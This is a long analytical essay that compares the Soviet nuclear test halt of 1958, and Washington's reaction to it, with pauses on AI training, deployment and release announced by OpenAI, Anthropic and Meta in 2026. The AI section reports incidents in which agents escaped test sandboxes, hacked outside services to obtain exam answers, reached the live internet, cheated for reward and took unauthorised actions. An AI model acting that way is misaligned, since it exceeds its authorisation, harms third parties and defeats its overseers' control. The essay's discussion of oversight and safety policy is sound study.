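# Would an announced AI pause be read as propaganda or as credible restraint? The 1958 nuclear test halt as a guide

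## The Soviet test halt of March 1958 and how it was received

A pause announcement is a public statement that a company or state has stopped or delayed some AI development or release, without a binding agreement with others. AI companies began making such announcements in 2026, and observers disagreed about whether they were restraint, marketing or an attempt to preserve a lead. Governments had much the same argument about nuclear weapons in the spring of 1958, when the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing them and asked the United States and Britain to stop too. American officials called this propaganda within the hour, but within five months President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests. The parallel is limited because a government with an arsenal differs from a company with a product. But many of the American papers from 1958 are now open, so one can compare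 what officials told the public with what they told each other.

### Before the announcement

In 1958 only the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had nuclear weapons. They tested new warheads by exploding them, mostly in the open air, which put radioactive dust into the atmosphere. This fallout came down far from the test sites and worried people who had no part in the arms race. In January 1958 the Secretary-General of the United Nations received an appeal signed by 9,235 academics from 44 countries. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, quoted that figure to his Chinese ally that spring in *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai* (1958).

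Both sides said they wanted testing to end, but they disagreed about the terms. Soviet diplomats reminded the United Nations that their government had proposed an immediate stop as early as May 1955. In August 1957, Eisenhower agreed to suspend tests for up to two years, but only as part of a first disarmament agreement with conditions and safeguards (*Statement by the President After Authorizing Inclusion of Nuclear Test Suspension*, 1957). The Americans also wanted an end to the production of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs), verified by inspectors.

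Some of Eisenhower's advisers saw that this position was failing to persuade people abroad. A *Memorandum to the President* (1958), dated 14 February, warned that people now regarded an end to testing as "long overdue, and forced from a reluctant United States". It proposed a campaign to explain the risks of stopping. According to the State Department's historians, in *Summary of Print Volume III*, Harold Stassen, the President's disarmament adviser, and Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, instead wanted a new American proposal. Both feared that slow reactions were leaving the country morally isolated.

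In late March the White House came close to announcing a halt first. The Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, put the idea to Eisenhower at a meeting with the heads of the Defense Department, the armed forces, the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that built and tested the bombs. Dulles's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* records that the intelligence agencies thought Khrushchev might announce a suspension within two or three days, which would put the United States in an awkward position before world opinion. Dulles wanted the President to declare, as that summer's Pacific tests opened, that the country did not intend to test again for two years after them.

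The statement Dulles had drafted closely resembles what the Soviet Union did a week later. The United States would finish its own test series and then stop by its own decision, without a treaty or inspectors, while keeping the right to resume if resumption was "in the interest of the free world". Officials had just considered this timing for the United States, and within days they found it suspicious when the Soviet Union used it.

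AEC chairman Lewis Strauss, Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles, and General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, strongly opposed the plan. Eisenhower asked whether a routine administrative notice might do instead, but the group saw difficulties with that too. Dulles said he was most impressed by Twining's suggestion that allies might think the Americans had become frightened. He also worried that the British and West German leaders, Harold Macmillan and Konrad Adenauer, would look foolish if nobody had prepared them.

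Strauss had brought an alternative, which survives in the State Department's *Draft Presidential Statement*: a two-year halt in the production of uranium-235 and plutonium, which inspectors could check easily because the plants were large and few. Dulles answered that this would do little for public relations because it repeated an old American theme, and that it required talks with allies first, so it could not pre-empt Khrushchev. The group adopted neither paper. *Memorandum for the Record by Goodpaster* dates the meeting to 24 March. Goodpaster, an aide to the President, also noted that Strauss called the next day to say Dulles had come round to his view. This is Strauss's own account of a conversation that suited him, though Dulles did defend the decision in public a week later.

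On 24 March Eisenhower attended a discussion of how to pre-empt a Soviet statement announcing a test halt. Two days later a reporter asked him whether the administration had any information that a Soviet halt was a real possibility. *The President's News Conference* (1958) records his reply that anything was possible and that he knew nothing about the possibility of such a statement. At the same news conference he announced that the United States would invite United Nations scientists to watch a large explosion in the Pacific with drastically reduced fallout.

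### The announcement and the first replies

On 31 March 1958 the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, decided that the country would stop testing atomic and hydrogen weapons. Soviet scientists had finished their most extensive test series yet only days before, according to an AEC history in the archive of ICAAD, an advocacy group. In *Cessation of Nuclear Tests* (1958), a newsletter published the same day as the decision, the Federation of American Scientists noted that Moscow had given no start date for the halt.

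Khrushchev gave the halt's start date, 31 March, in letters to Eisenhower and Macmillan on 4 April. He cited the danger of fallout as his reason for refusing further delay and asked both governments to stop testing too. If they continued, the Soviet Union would "consider itself, in the interests of security, free of the assumed commitment", according to the translation in *End of Nuclear Tests* (1958), printed in the Christchurch *Press*, a New Zealand daily. In a letter to Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, on the same day, he also argued that three countries could still reach an agreement relatively easily, and that this would become harder as others acquired the bomb.

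The United States had announced its spring test series, code-named Hardtack, months earlier, and the first explosions were due in April. Unless Eisenhower cancelled the series, the Soviet Union could invoke the escape clause within weeks of announcing its halt, and Khrushchev could say that the Americans had ended it.

American officials had expected the announcement for days, and the State Department released a prepared statement within an hour. It called the halt a propaganda manoeuvre and warned the free world against lowering its defences for a promise that the Soviet Union could secretly break at any time. On 1 April Dulles told reporters that the White House had considered an American halt. He said the country could not embark on such a plan merely for propaganda, as the Christchurch paper reported in *Nuclear Test Ban* (1958). Senator Hubert Humphrey, a leading Democrat on disarmament,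 then claimed that Dulles himself had advised the President against it. The record of 24 March shows nearly the opposite, with Dulles proposing the halt and the soldiers and Strauss resisting it, but Humphrey was closer to the truth if Strauss's report of the following day is right. Dulles's explanation was also incomplete, because he had recommended the halt largely for its effect on world opinion and had faulted Strauss's alternative for offering too little of that effect.

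That week Dulles conceded that the Russians had scored "a certain propaganda victory, or at least, a success", as quoted in *Time* magazine. The magazine's writer shrewdly observed of the American response that people generally call something propaganda only when it influences others, and so risk thinking other people more gullible than they are.

Many editors agreed with the government that the move was propaganda but attacked the government anyway. The *Cleveland Plain Dealer*, in a sample that the New Zealand paper printed as *Press Views On A-Test Ban* (1958), called it propaganda "of the most effective sort" and expected it to win over millions who feared fallout. The *Providence Journal* objected that officials had publicly predicted the move but were unprepared when it came, offering only "stale complaints" about insincerity.

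Another digest, *World Reactions To Soviet A-Bomb Move* (1958), suggests that opinion abroad varied more. London's *Daily Sketch* treated the announcement as an April Fool's trick, while other British papers wanted to take it at face value and urged Britain to make a similar gesture. In Paris, *Le Figaro* refused to take seriously a declaration that included no means of control. The Chinese Communist Party's *People's Daily* predicted "boundless gratitude" around the world. Adenauer saw a possible opening to the controlled abolition of atomic weapons, if the offer was serious. The Christchurch paper reported in *Decision To Halt Atom Tests* (1958) that H. V. Evatt, the leader of the Australian opposition, had said in Sydney that nobody should dismiss the halt as propaganda, because it might prove a turning point for disarmament.

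In his reply of 8 April, *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R.* (1958), Eisenhower wrote that it seemed peculiar for a government that had just finished tests "of unprecedented intensity" to promise in bold headlines that it would not test again and add in small type that it might. He argued that the weapons were the real problem and that testing would naturally stop once governments had dealt with them. He also reviewed his earlier proposals and the Soviet refusals. His one practical offer, near the end, was for technicians from both sides to begin at once to study what controls a dependable agreement would need.

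That offer mattered more than the rest of the letter, but Eisenhower and Dulles were not sure how far it went. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that, on the day of the reply, they discussed by telephone whether they had just agreed to study inspection of a test halt without also studying a stop to weapons production. Eisenhower thought the matter "not an easy one". They concluded that supervision in any field would be a step forward. The United States had insisted for years on treating these measures as a package, and it was now beginning to separate them.

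### From the reply to the moratorium

On 26 April, as the Hardtack tests were getting under way, Dulles met with four outside advisers, Strauss, Quarles and James Killian, the President's science adviser. The record of the meeting, which went to the White House with *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (1958), shows officials arguing over a test halt, which the government had refused a month before.

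Killian reported that the President's scientists now favoured an inspected halt at the end of Hardtack, on military grounds. He said that the United States would by then lead in warheads and that a workable inspection system was possible. Quarles accepted that American warheads were better but thought that the two countries needed different things from testing, so the same halt would affect them differently. Strauss called the whole subject a false issue because the danger lay in nuclear war, not in tests. He added that a freeze would leave the Soviet Union with proven warheads and the missiles to carry them, and the United States without defences. He also doubted that a halt would win much goodwill, since even Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" plan to put nuclear material to peaceful uses had earned only brief credit.

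Dulles replied that unless the United States showed within months that it wanted fewer arms, it might lose Japan, Germany and Britain as allies over the next few years. He asked whether Americans wanted better bombs "at the cost of moral isolation". Two of the advisers, Robert Lovett and John McCloy, supported a halt so that Eisenhower could announce it on his own instead of having to concede it to Khrushchev at a summit. General Alfred Gruenther worried that the United States would find it hard to resume testing once it had stopped.

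Four days later, Dulles sent Eisenhower his recommendation in a State Department memorandum dated 30 April 1958. He wrote that the "slight military gains" from more testing appeared smaller than the political losses. He proposed a conditional halt after Hardtack, with the United States choosing how and when.

The State Department's historians give the Soviet announcement a central place in the change in American policy. In their account, it forced the administration to choose between a halt and tests that would look warlike, and officials agreed that they needed a more flexible position. The documents show that pressure, but they also show other causes, including Killian's technical findings and the wish to avoid a summit. In the record of 26 April, nobody argued that Soviet restraint deserved American restraint in return. Dulles still did not believe Khrushchev was sincere, but he had concluded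 that too many people in allied countries would not share his disbelief or would not care.

The technical talks opened in Geneva on 2 July and ended on 21 August with agreement that a detection system was feasible. Neither the talks nor the prospect of a halt slowed the American tests. On 10 July, according to Greene's *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (1958), the President was inclined to tell the AEC to add any tests it really needed to the current series, since a political decision would probably come soon. The AEC history lists thirty-five shots in the Pacific between April and August, and nineteen more in Nevada in a second phase that ended on 30 October. According to the same history, testing became more urgent as a ban came closer.

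American officials took great care over how their own announcement would look. In an August cable, *Telegram Secto 8 From John Foster Dulles at USUN* (1958), Dulles was content with one point of wording because it would be "substantially identical" with the Supreme Soviet's decision of 31 March. Eisenhower's staff considered a nine-month halt, but Goodpaster noted in *Memorandum of Conference with the President* that the United States would seem to be stopping only until its next test series was ready. Eisenhower had made the same charge against Khrushchev in April. The British Foreign Secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, disliked the draft for another reason. He argued, in a conversation recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, that without a link to Soviet cooperation on inspection, the West would be giving away something fundamental for nothing.

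On 22 August, Eisenhower offered to withhold American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". Like the Soviet promise, his had an escape clause and would take effect only after a large series of the country's own tests. It differed in that it was tied to negotiations and had a fixed term.

The Soviet Union resumed testing in late September at its Arctic proving ground. The Americans had exploded dozens of devices since Khrushchev's letter, so the Soviet government was within the terms it had published. The halt had lasted nearly six months, through the entire Pacific phase of Hardtack. The dates alone don't show whether this was real forbearance under provocation or the ordinary interval that laboratories need between large test series.

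Negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October, and the United States and Britain stopped testing. On 7 November, Eisenhower announced in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons by the Soviet Union* (1958) that Soviet tests had continued at a second site after the talks began. He said this released the United States from its offer, but that it would continue to withhold tests for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped testing, and the three powers observed an informal moratorium.

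The testing moratorium held for almost three years, although not everyone was comfortable with it. In a 1960 discussion recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, the President suggested setting off some large conventional explosions and wondered aloud whether somebody might secretly include a nuclear component. The official taking notes urged him, not for the first time, to drop the idea. Gruenther's worry of 1958 also proved sound. In 1961, the *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* advised that the United States would need a major propaganda effort well before any return to testing if it was to avoid political damage.

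The Soviet Union ended the moratorium by resuming its tests in September 1961. In October the American and British governments drafted an appeal urging Moscow to suspend them while negotiators worked quickly on a treaty (Rusk, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1961). Another October draft, in Stevenson's *Telegram 1123 from USUN, October 7*, was much harsher. Under its terms, the United States would go ahead with tests in all environments, including the atmosphere, unless there was a treaty within thirty days.

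### Why the gesture was hard to dismiss

The timing of the Soviet halt was enough to raise suspicion in April 1958, because a government that has just finished its tests loses little by promising to stop, at least for a while. *Nuclear Tests* (1958), by the editor of the Christchurch paper, concluded that the Soviet leaders were well satisfied with their arsenal and had acted more for political effect than from concern about fallout. That may well be right, but the editor inferred it from the timing. Khrushchev's letters state his reasons, but he could have written the same words without meaning them.

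The same editor still expected the announcement to have an immense effect among uncommitted nations and in Japan, Germany and Britain. Five features help explain why so many sceptics agreed. The announcement was simple, people expected to notice a breach, it answered the public's fear of fallout, it asked the other side to stop testing too, and the other side was about to hold tests. This list is an interpretation that no official in 1958 drew up in this form, but each item appears in what people said and wrote at the time.

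The Soviet position was easy to understand: the Soviet Union had stopped testing and wanted the other nuclear powers to stop too. The American position was harder to follow because it involved a proposed end to weapons production, Atoms for Peace, and "Open Skies", Eisenhower's 1955 plan for aerial inspection. His reply of 8 April covered all of these before offering technical talks. At an official American briefing just after Dulles's press conference, someone reported a list of seventeen past proposals and asked how to get them into the newspapers. According to notes in the Nuclear Secrecy archive, the Americans had taken the initiative on all of them, "but somehow when the Soviets make any proposals this is big news".

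Dulles had observed earlier, in a National Security Council discussion in the ICAAD archive, that ordinary people in many countries went along with the "simplified Soviet views" on disarmament, while their governments mostly thought the American position sound. The American argument may have been the better one, since weapons kill more people than tests and a country can keep building bombs of proven design without testing. Eisenhower and Dulles still believed in it but concluded that the public wanted the tests to stop regardless. By August Dulles wanted the American statement to be "as simple as possible" because its purpose was to influence world opinion (*Telegram Secto 13 From John Foster Dulles at USUN*, 1958).

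The American objection that the Soviets might cheat had a weakness, which Eleanor Roosevelt pointed out in her newspaper column *My Day* (3 April 1958). She granted that the government could complain that it had no means of checking, but wrote that people everywhere would assume the Americans could detect a Soviet test, and would ask their governments to improve the machinery if it fell short. Eisenhower had given people some reason to assume this. Asked about detection on 26 March, he had said that any sizable test ought to show up with proper inspection facilities, and that the doubt concerned explosions of a fraction of a kiloton. A nuclear test is a discrete and violent event, so a promise to stop testing seemed easier to police, at least to the public, than a promise about stockpiles or intentions. Khrushchev weakened the objection further. *U.S. Says Russia Is Distorting Issues* (1958),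 in the Christchurch paper, reported him as saying that he would accept international supervision if the lack of inspection was what held the Americans and British back. Dulles's advisers expected him to accept very little.

Because people feared fallout, the announcement reached an audience that no argument about missiles would have reached. In an appeal to the British Parliament, which the Christchurch paper reported as *Appeal by Russia* (1958), the Supreme Soviet said that every explosion harmed living people and their descendants. American officials thought this greatly exaggerated and had scientific reports to cite, but they knew the reports would not help them much. James Wadsworth, one of the American disarmament negotiators, told Dulles's April meeting that a forthcoming United Nations study was overwhelmingly reassuring, but that one or two sentences in it about genetic danger would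 take all the headlines. In a May statement (Nuclear Secrecy, 1958), the AEC's General Advisory Committee called most of the popular arguments against testing unsound, but also reported widespread unease, which many sincere scientists shared.

The official American answer to the fear of fallout was a "clean" bomb that produced less of it. Eisenhower said at his 30 April news conference that at least 40 percent of the new tests had this as their main purpose. Eleanor Roosevelt found no enthusiasm for the idea. She wrote that people did not care whether a bomb produced less fallout, since "they want no bombs".

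Because Khrushchev asked for a matching halt, continued American testing amounted to a refusal. Had he only declared that Soviet testing was over, Eisenhower could have welcomed the news, doubted it and carried on. The Christchurch editor wrote that others would call the West unwilling to disarm if it did not follow, and would say it had given in to Soviet demands if it did. The escape clause added to this pressure, even though it looks like the weakest part of the announcement, because the Soviet Union could blame any resumption of its tests on somebody else's refusal to stop. Roosevelt thought this put the Soviet Union "in a perfect position", since she expected the United States and Britain to bear the whole responsibility for continued testing.

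The United States refused to join the halt and went on testing in the Pacific. On 25 April American diplomats invited foreign scientists to watch the tests, and the Soviet Union declined on 8 May. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it said that attending would mean sharing responsibility for dangerous experiments, and it accused the Americans of trying to make the United Nations an accomplice. Meanwhile, four members of a pacifist committee had set out for the test area in a thirty-foot ketch, the *Golden Rule*, and a federal court in Honolulu convicted them of criminal contempt. The Soviet halt was a bigger story than it would have been in a quiet year, because each new American test reminded people that the Soviet Union had said it would stop.

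## The AI pauses announced in 2026

Newspaper readers in 1958 understood what it meant when a country stopped testing nuclear weapons. An AI company's pause is harder to interpret, because companies build a model in stages and can halt one stage while continuing the others.

### How companies make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Its developer begins with pretraining, usually the largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. A language model mostly does this by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text, while software adjusts the model's billions of internal settings, called weights, to improve the predictions.

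Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or finding a security hole, in simulated settings called environments, and it receives a reward when it succeeds. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, explains that a model can learn to earn the reward in ways its trainers did not intend, such as cheating on a test.

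Running a trained model is called inference, and a company's own staff do it before customers see the model, both to test it and to get work done. This internal use considerably affects the pace of research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude had written over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. Release comes last, often to selected partners before the general public.

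A training pause halts pretraining or RL. A company that postpones pretraining can keep selling its current models, but its next generation will arrive late. A deployment pause stops people and automated agents from running a model that already exists, including inside the company. A release pause keeps a model from customers, so the developer gives up sales, but it may keep using the model and training its successor.

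Press reports sometimes confuse these stages. In August, OpenAI paused a large reinforcement learning run. AFP's report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, said that a model takes in enormous amounts of text and images during a training run, which describes pretraining.

### What stopped, and for how long

The table lists the pauses by the date on which the public learned of them.

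| Made public (2026) | Company | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | Length and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Some development of the Astra model | Work that met stricter security controls | Possible "Critical" hacking ability | Many workloads still on hold on 18 August; Astra's release on 3 September |
| 18 August | OpenAI | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities | Two weeks; over before the announcement |
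| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Need for more evidence of safety | Restart on 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments; outside cybersecurity tests | Other training | Unauthorised actions by its models | "Several weeks"; disclosure came afterwards |
| 15 September | Meta | Launch of a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security concerns | Unclear |
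| By 26 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | Security tests using AI agents | A model's escape onto the internet | 11 days, to 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Training, from 1 October | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | Indefinite when reported |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | No halt to RL announced | A higher standard of security and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |

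The August pauses followed an accident. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that act through software tools with little supervision) broke out of a closed test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity exam.

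A separate concern was Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model that had no part in the attack. On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, and it told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

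OpenAI published the fuller announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, on 18 August. It covered several pauses at different stages. The two-week halt to RL training had already ended, while the largest planned RL run was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) also describes a partial deployment pause. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or reach the internet, and had then let workloads resume one by one. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that research in other areas and work on customer products continued throughout.

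OpenAI's representatives gave different explanations for these measures. According to Forlini, the company told journalists that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its head of research, Mia Glaese, told a briefing the same day that everything the company was doing was "intended to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again". The company's later account is closer to Glaese's. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused some training for two weeks after the incident to harden its infrastructure.

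OpenAI restarted the large RL run on 28 August, though it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Six days later it released Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, called a "generational leap", according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). OpenAI described the runs it held longest as being for future versions of Astra, so the released version did not depend on them. But the two-week pause also halted some of Astra's own training, which probably delayed Astra.

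Anthropic disclosed its summer pause on 31 August, in a post titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using its higher-risk RL environments. Nolan traces the pause to two incidents that Anthropic had reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters, and had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April. Both companies named their RL environments as a source of the misbehaviour, so their RL pauses at least stopped the activity they suspected.

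Despite OpenAI's upgrades, one of its research models soon exploited a configuration error, in September, to gain limited access to the internet. Kahn (2026) reported the resulting pause on 26 September in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. This pause was broader than the August one. OpenAI said it was stopping "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). In the narrower sense, it was therefore both a training pause and a deployment pause.

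OpenAI still ran some agents during the pause, setting teams of them to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, and some escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and then resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That figure fits the other reported dates. Eleven days earlier was Sunday, 20 September, the date the Press Trust of India gave for the escape, and Kahn's article places the escape on the previous weekend. All of these reports rely on OpenAI's own account.

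Two of the pauses concerned releases. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated model planned for October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised. Three days after the news broke, OpenAI was training frontier models again, while Astra remained unavailable to customers.

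Less is known about Meta's delay. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned it in mid-September while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Meta had disclosed in August that a Muse model hacked another company during a badly configured security test, but it is unclear from Zuckerberg's reported remarks whether this caused the delay.

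Anthropic's second pause is the only one in the table that affected pretraining. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that it had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights, which a thief could copy and run, and the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January.

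Anthropic may also have paused releases. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile write-up of the essay, reports that the company has suspended the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The Associated Press and Axios reports on the same essay do not mention this, and the claim needs confirmation from a better source.

### Accidents, precautions and disclosure

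OpenAI paused RL in August, Anthropic did the same in that period, and OpenAI paused again in September. All three pauses followed incidents in which models had done something their developers had not authorised. Roon, an X user whom many people believe to be an OpenAI researcher, responded to the first two pauses by hoping that next time the companies would act "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events".

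In November, Amodei used the same word, writing that Anthropic had acted "proactively" and that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, contrasts this with OpenAI's September pause. The contrast is fair with respect to the immediate trigger, but Anthropic's own models had broken into three organisations' systems earlier in the year, which gave the company reason to want better security before it trained a stronger model.

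OpenAI's decisions to slow Astra and to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra were also preventive, since they were prompted by internal tests, not by harm to outsiders. With Astra, though, OpenAI had less freedom than "voluntary" implies. It had committed in its published framework to pausing development at the Critical threshold, so continuing would have meant breaking or rewriting that rule.

The Supreme Soviet announced its halt on the day it took effect, so anyone with a seismograph could begin monitoring it immediately. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's two-week pause and Anthropic's summer pause only after they had ended. OpenAI disclosed its September pause sooner, within a week of starting it. But it resumed training on 1 October and did not say so until 23 October, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That 22-day delay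 was twice as long as the pause.

Anthropic's pretraining delay was also under way before Amodei announced it. He said only that the decision was recent, so it is unclear whether it came before or after the company's initial public offering on 19 November. Anthropic raised $81 billion in that Nasdaq listing, the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's essay. The offering and the rise in the share price both became part of the argument over Anthropic's motives, though neither establishes why it delayed.

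### Pledges and appeals

Companies and their leaders also made several public statements in these months that didn't stop any work, though people often discussed them together with the pauses. Some were governance pledges, which are promises about how a company will develop AI or let others oversee it. Others were appeals for governments or rivals to act.

In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours. "Pacing" soon became the industry's preferred word. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called it the more anodyne term and noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic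 was stopping, despite their measures.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that AI was advancing faster than researchers could learn to understand and control it. He proposed embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing access inside a company), industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion*, 2026). Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies, but the essay did not announce a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised to admit evaluators too (Republic World, *I Love Technology but I Love People More*).

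The White House accord of 29 September was a collective pledge signed by President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, engage an external auditor and set up a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, has no legal force and does not require any signatory to pause, though OpenAI was already in a pause when it signed.

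Amodei's essay of 30 November is harder to classify because it combines a pause, a pledge and an appeal. Besides the pretraining delay, he promised an experimental 14-day wait after Anthropic trains any model that "advances the frontier" before the company uses it for research on making later models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. In effect, each new frontier model would have a short, partial deployment pause, but in November this was still a promise. Anthropic had also moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and was moving over 100 more, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

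Most of the essay concerned legislation, for which Amodei set out five principles. He asked for risk assessments, mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and evaluators with "employee-like access". He wanted authorities to be able to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also proposed writing his waiting period into law, with a length of 60 to 90 days. He did not ask for a general halt. He wrote that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

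A few hours later Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. They argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

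They suggested setting the thresholds using perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. Roughly, a model that gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of eight. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI has published its own scores, but Pachocki conceded that companies would find theirs hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the rules.

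OpenAI's leaders announced no new pause. They said OpenAI had undertaken the September pause "at a real competitive cost", and they cited it as a reason for common rules. They argued that a company that slows down alone cannot know whether its rivals are following comparable standards. According to Diario TI, the main difference between the two texts is that Amodei wanted the law to set the pace, while OpenAI's leaders relied on agreement among the companies and gave governments no specific role.

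Governments made the 1958 announcements, but no state appears to have announced a pause in its own AI development in 2026. The American government received notice of OpenAI's delay in August and sponsored the September accord, but on the day Trump signed the accord, he also vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

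## The case that announced pauses are positioning

Some critics of the 2026 announcements thought the companies had stopped nothing that mattered. Others accepted that a company had slowed down, or honestly wanted to, but objected that it stood to gain. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, made the second objection. He said Amodei was surely sincere in his September proposals but that they "would be good for his business over the long-term", according to Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*.

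The complaint that a pause is insincere needs different evidence from the complaint that it benefits the company. To show insincerity, a critic has to find that the work continued or that the company's leaders did not believe the reasons they gave. Proof that the company profited establishes neither, because a firm that closes a dangerous plant may protect both its neighbours and its shareholders. A halt can also be real and require little sacrifice, which was Eisenhower's complaint about Moscow in 1958.

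Much of the criticism came in the days after Amodei's essay of 12 September, which proposed a slowdown but announced no pause. Some of it therefore applies more to the proposals for joint rules than to the pauses that companies undertook alone.

### Capture and the freezing of a lead

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, accused Anthropic of it in October 2025, months before the first pause. He called the company's conduct a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's admiring profile, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026 he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driver-licensing offices notorious for their queues. He expected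 approval queues to delay new models while Chinese developers carried on.

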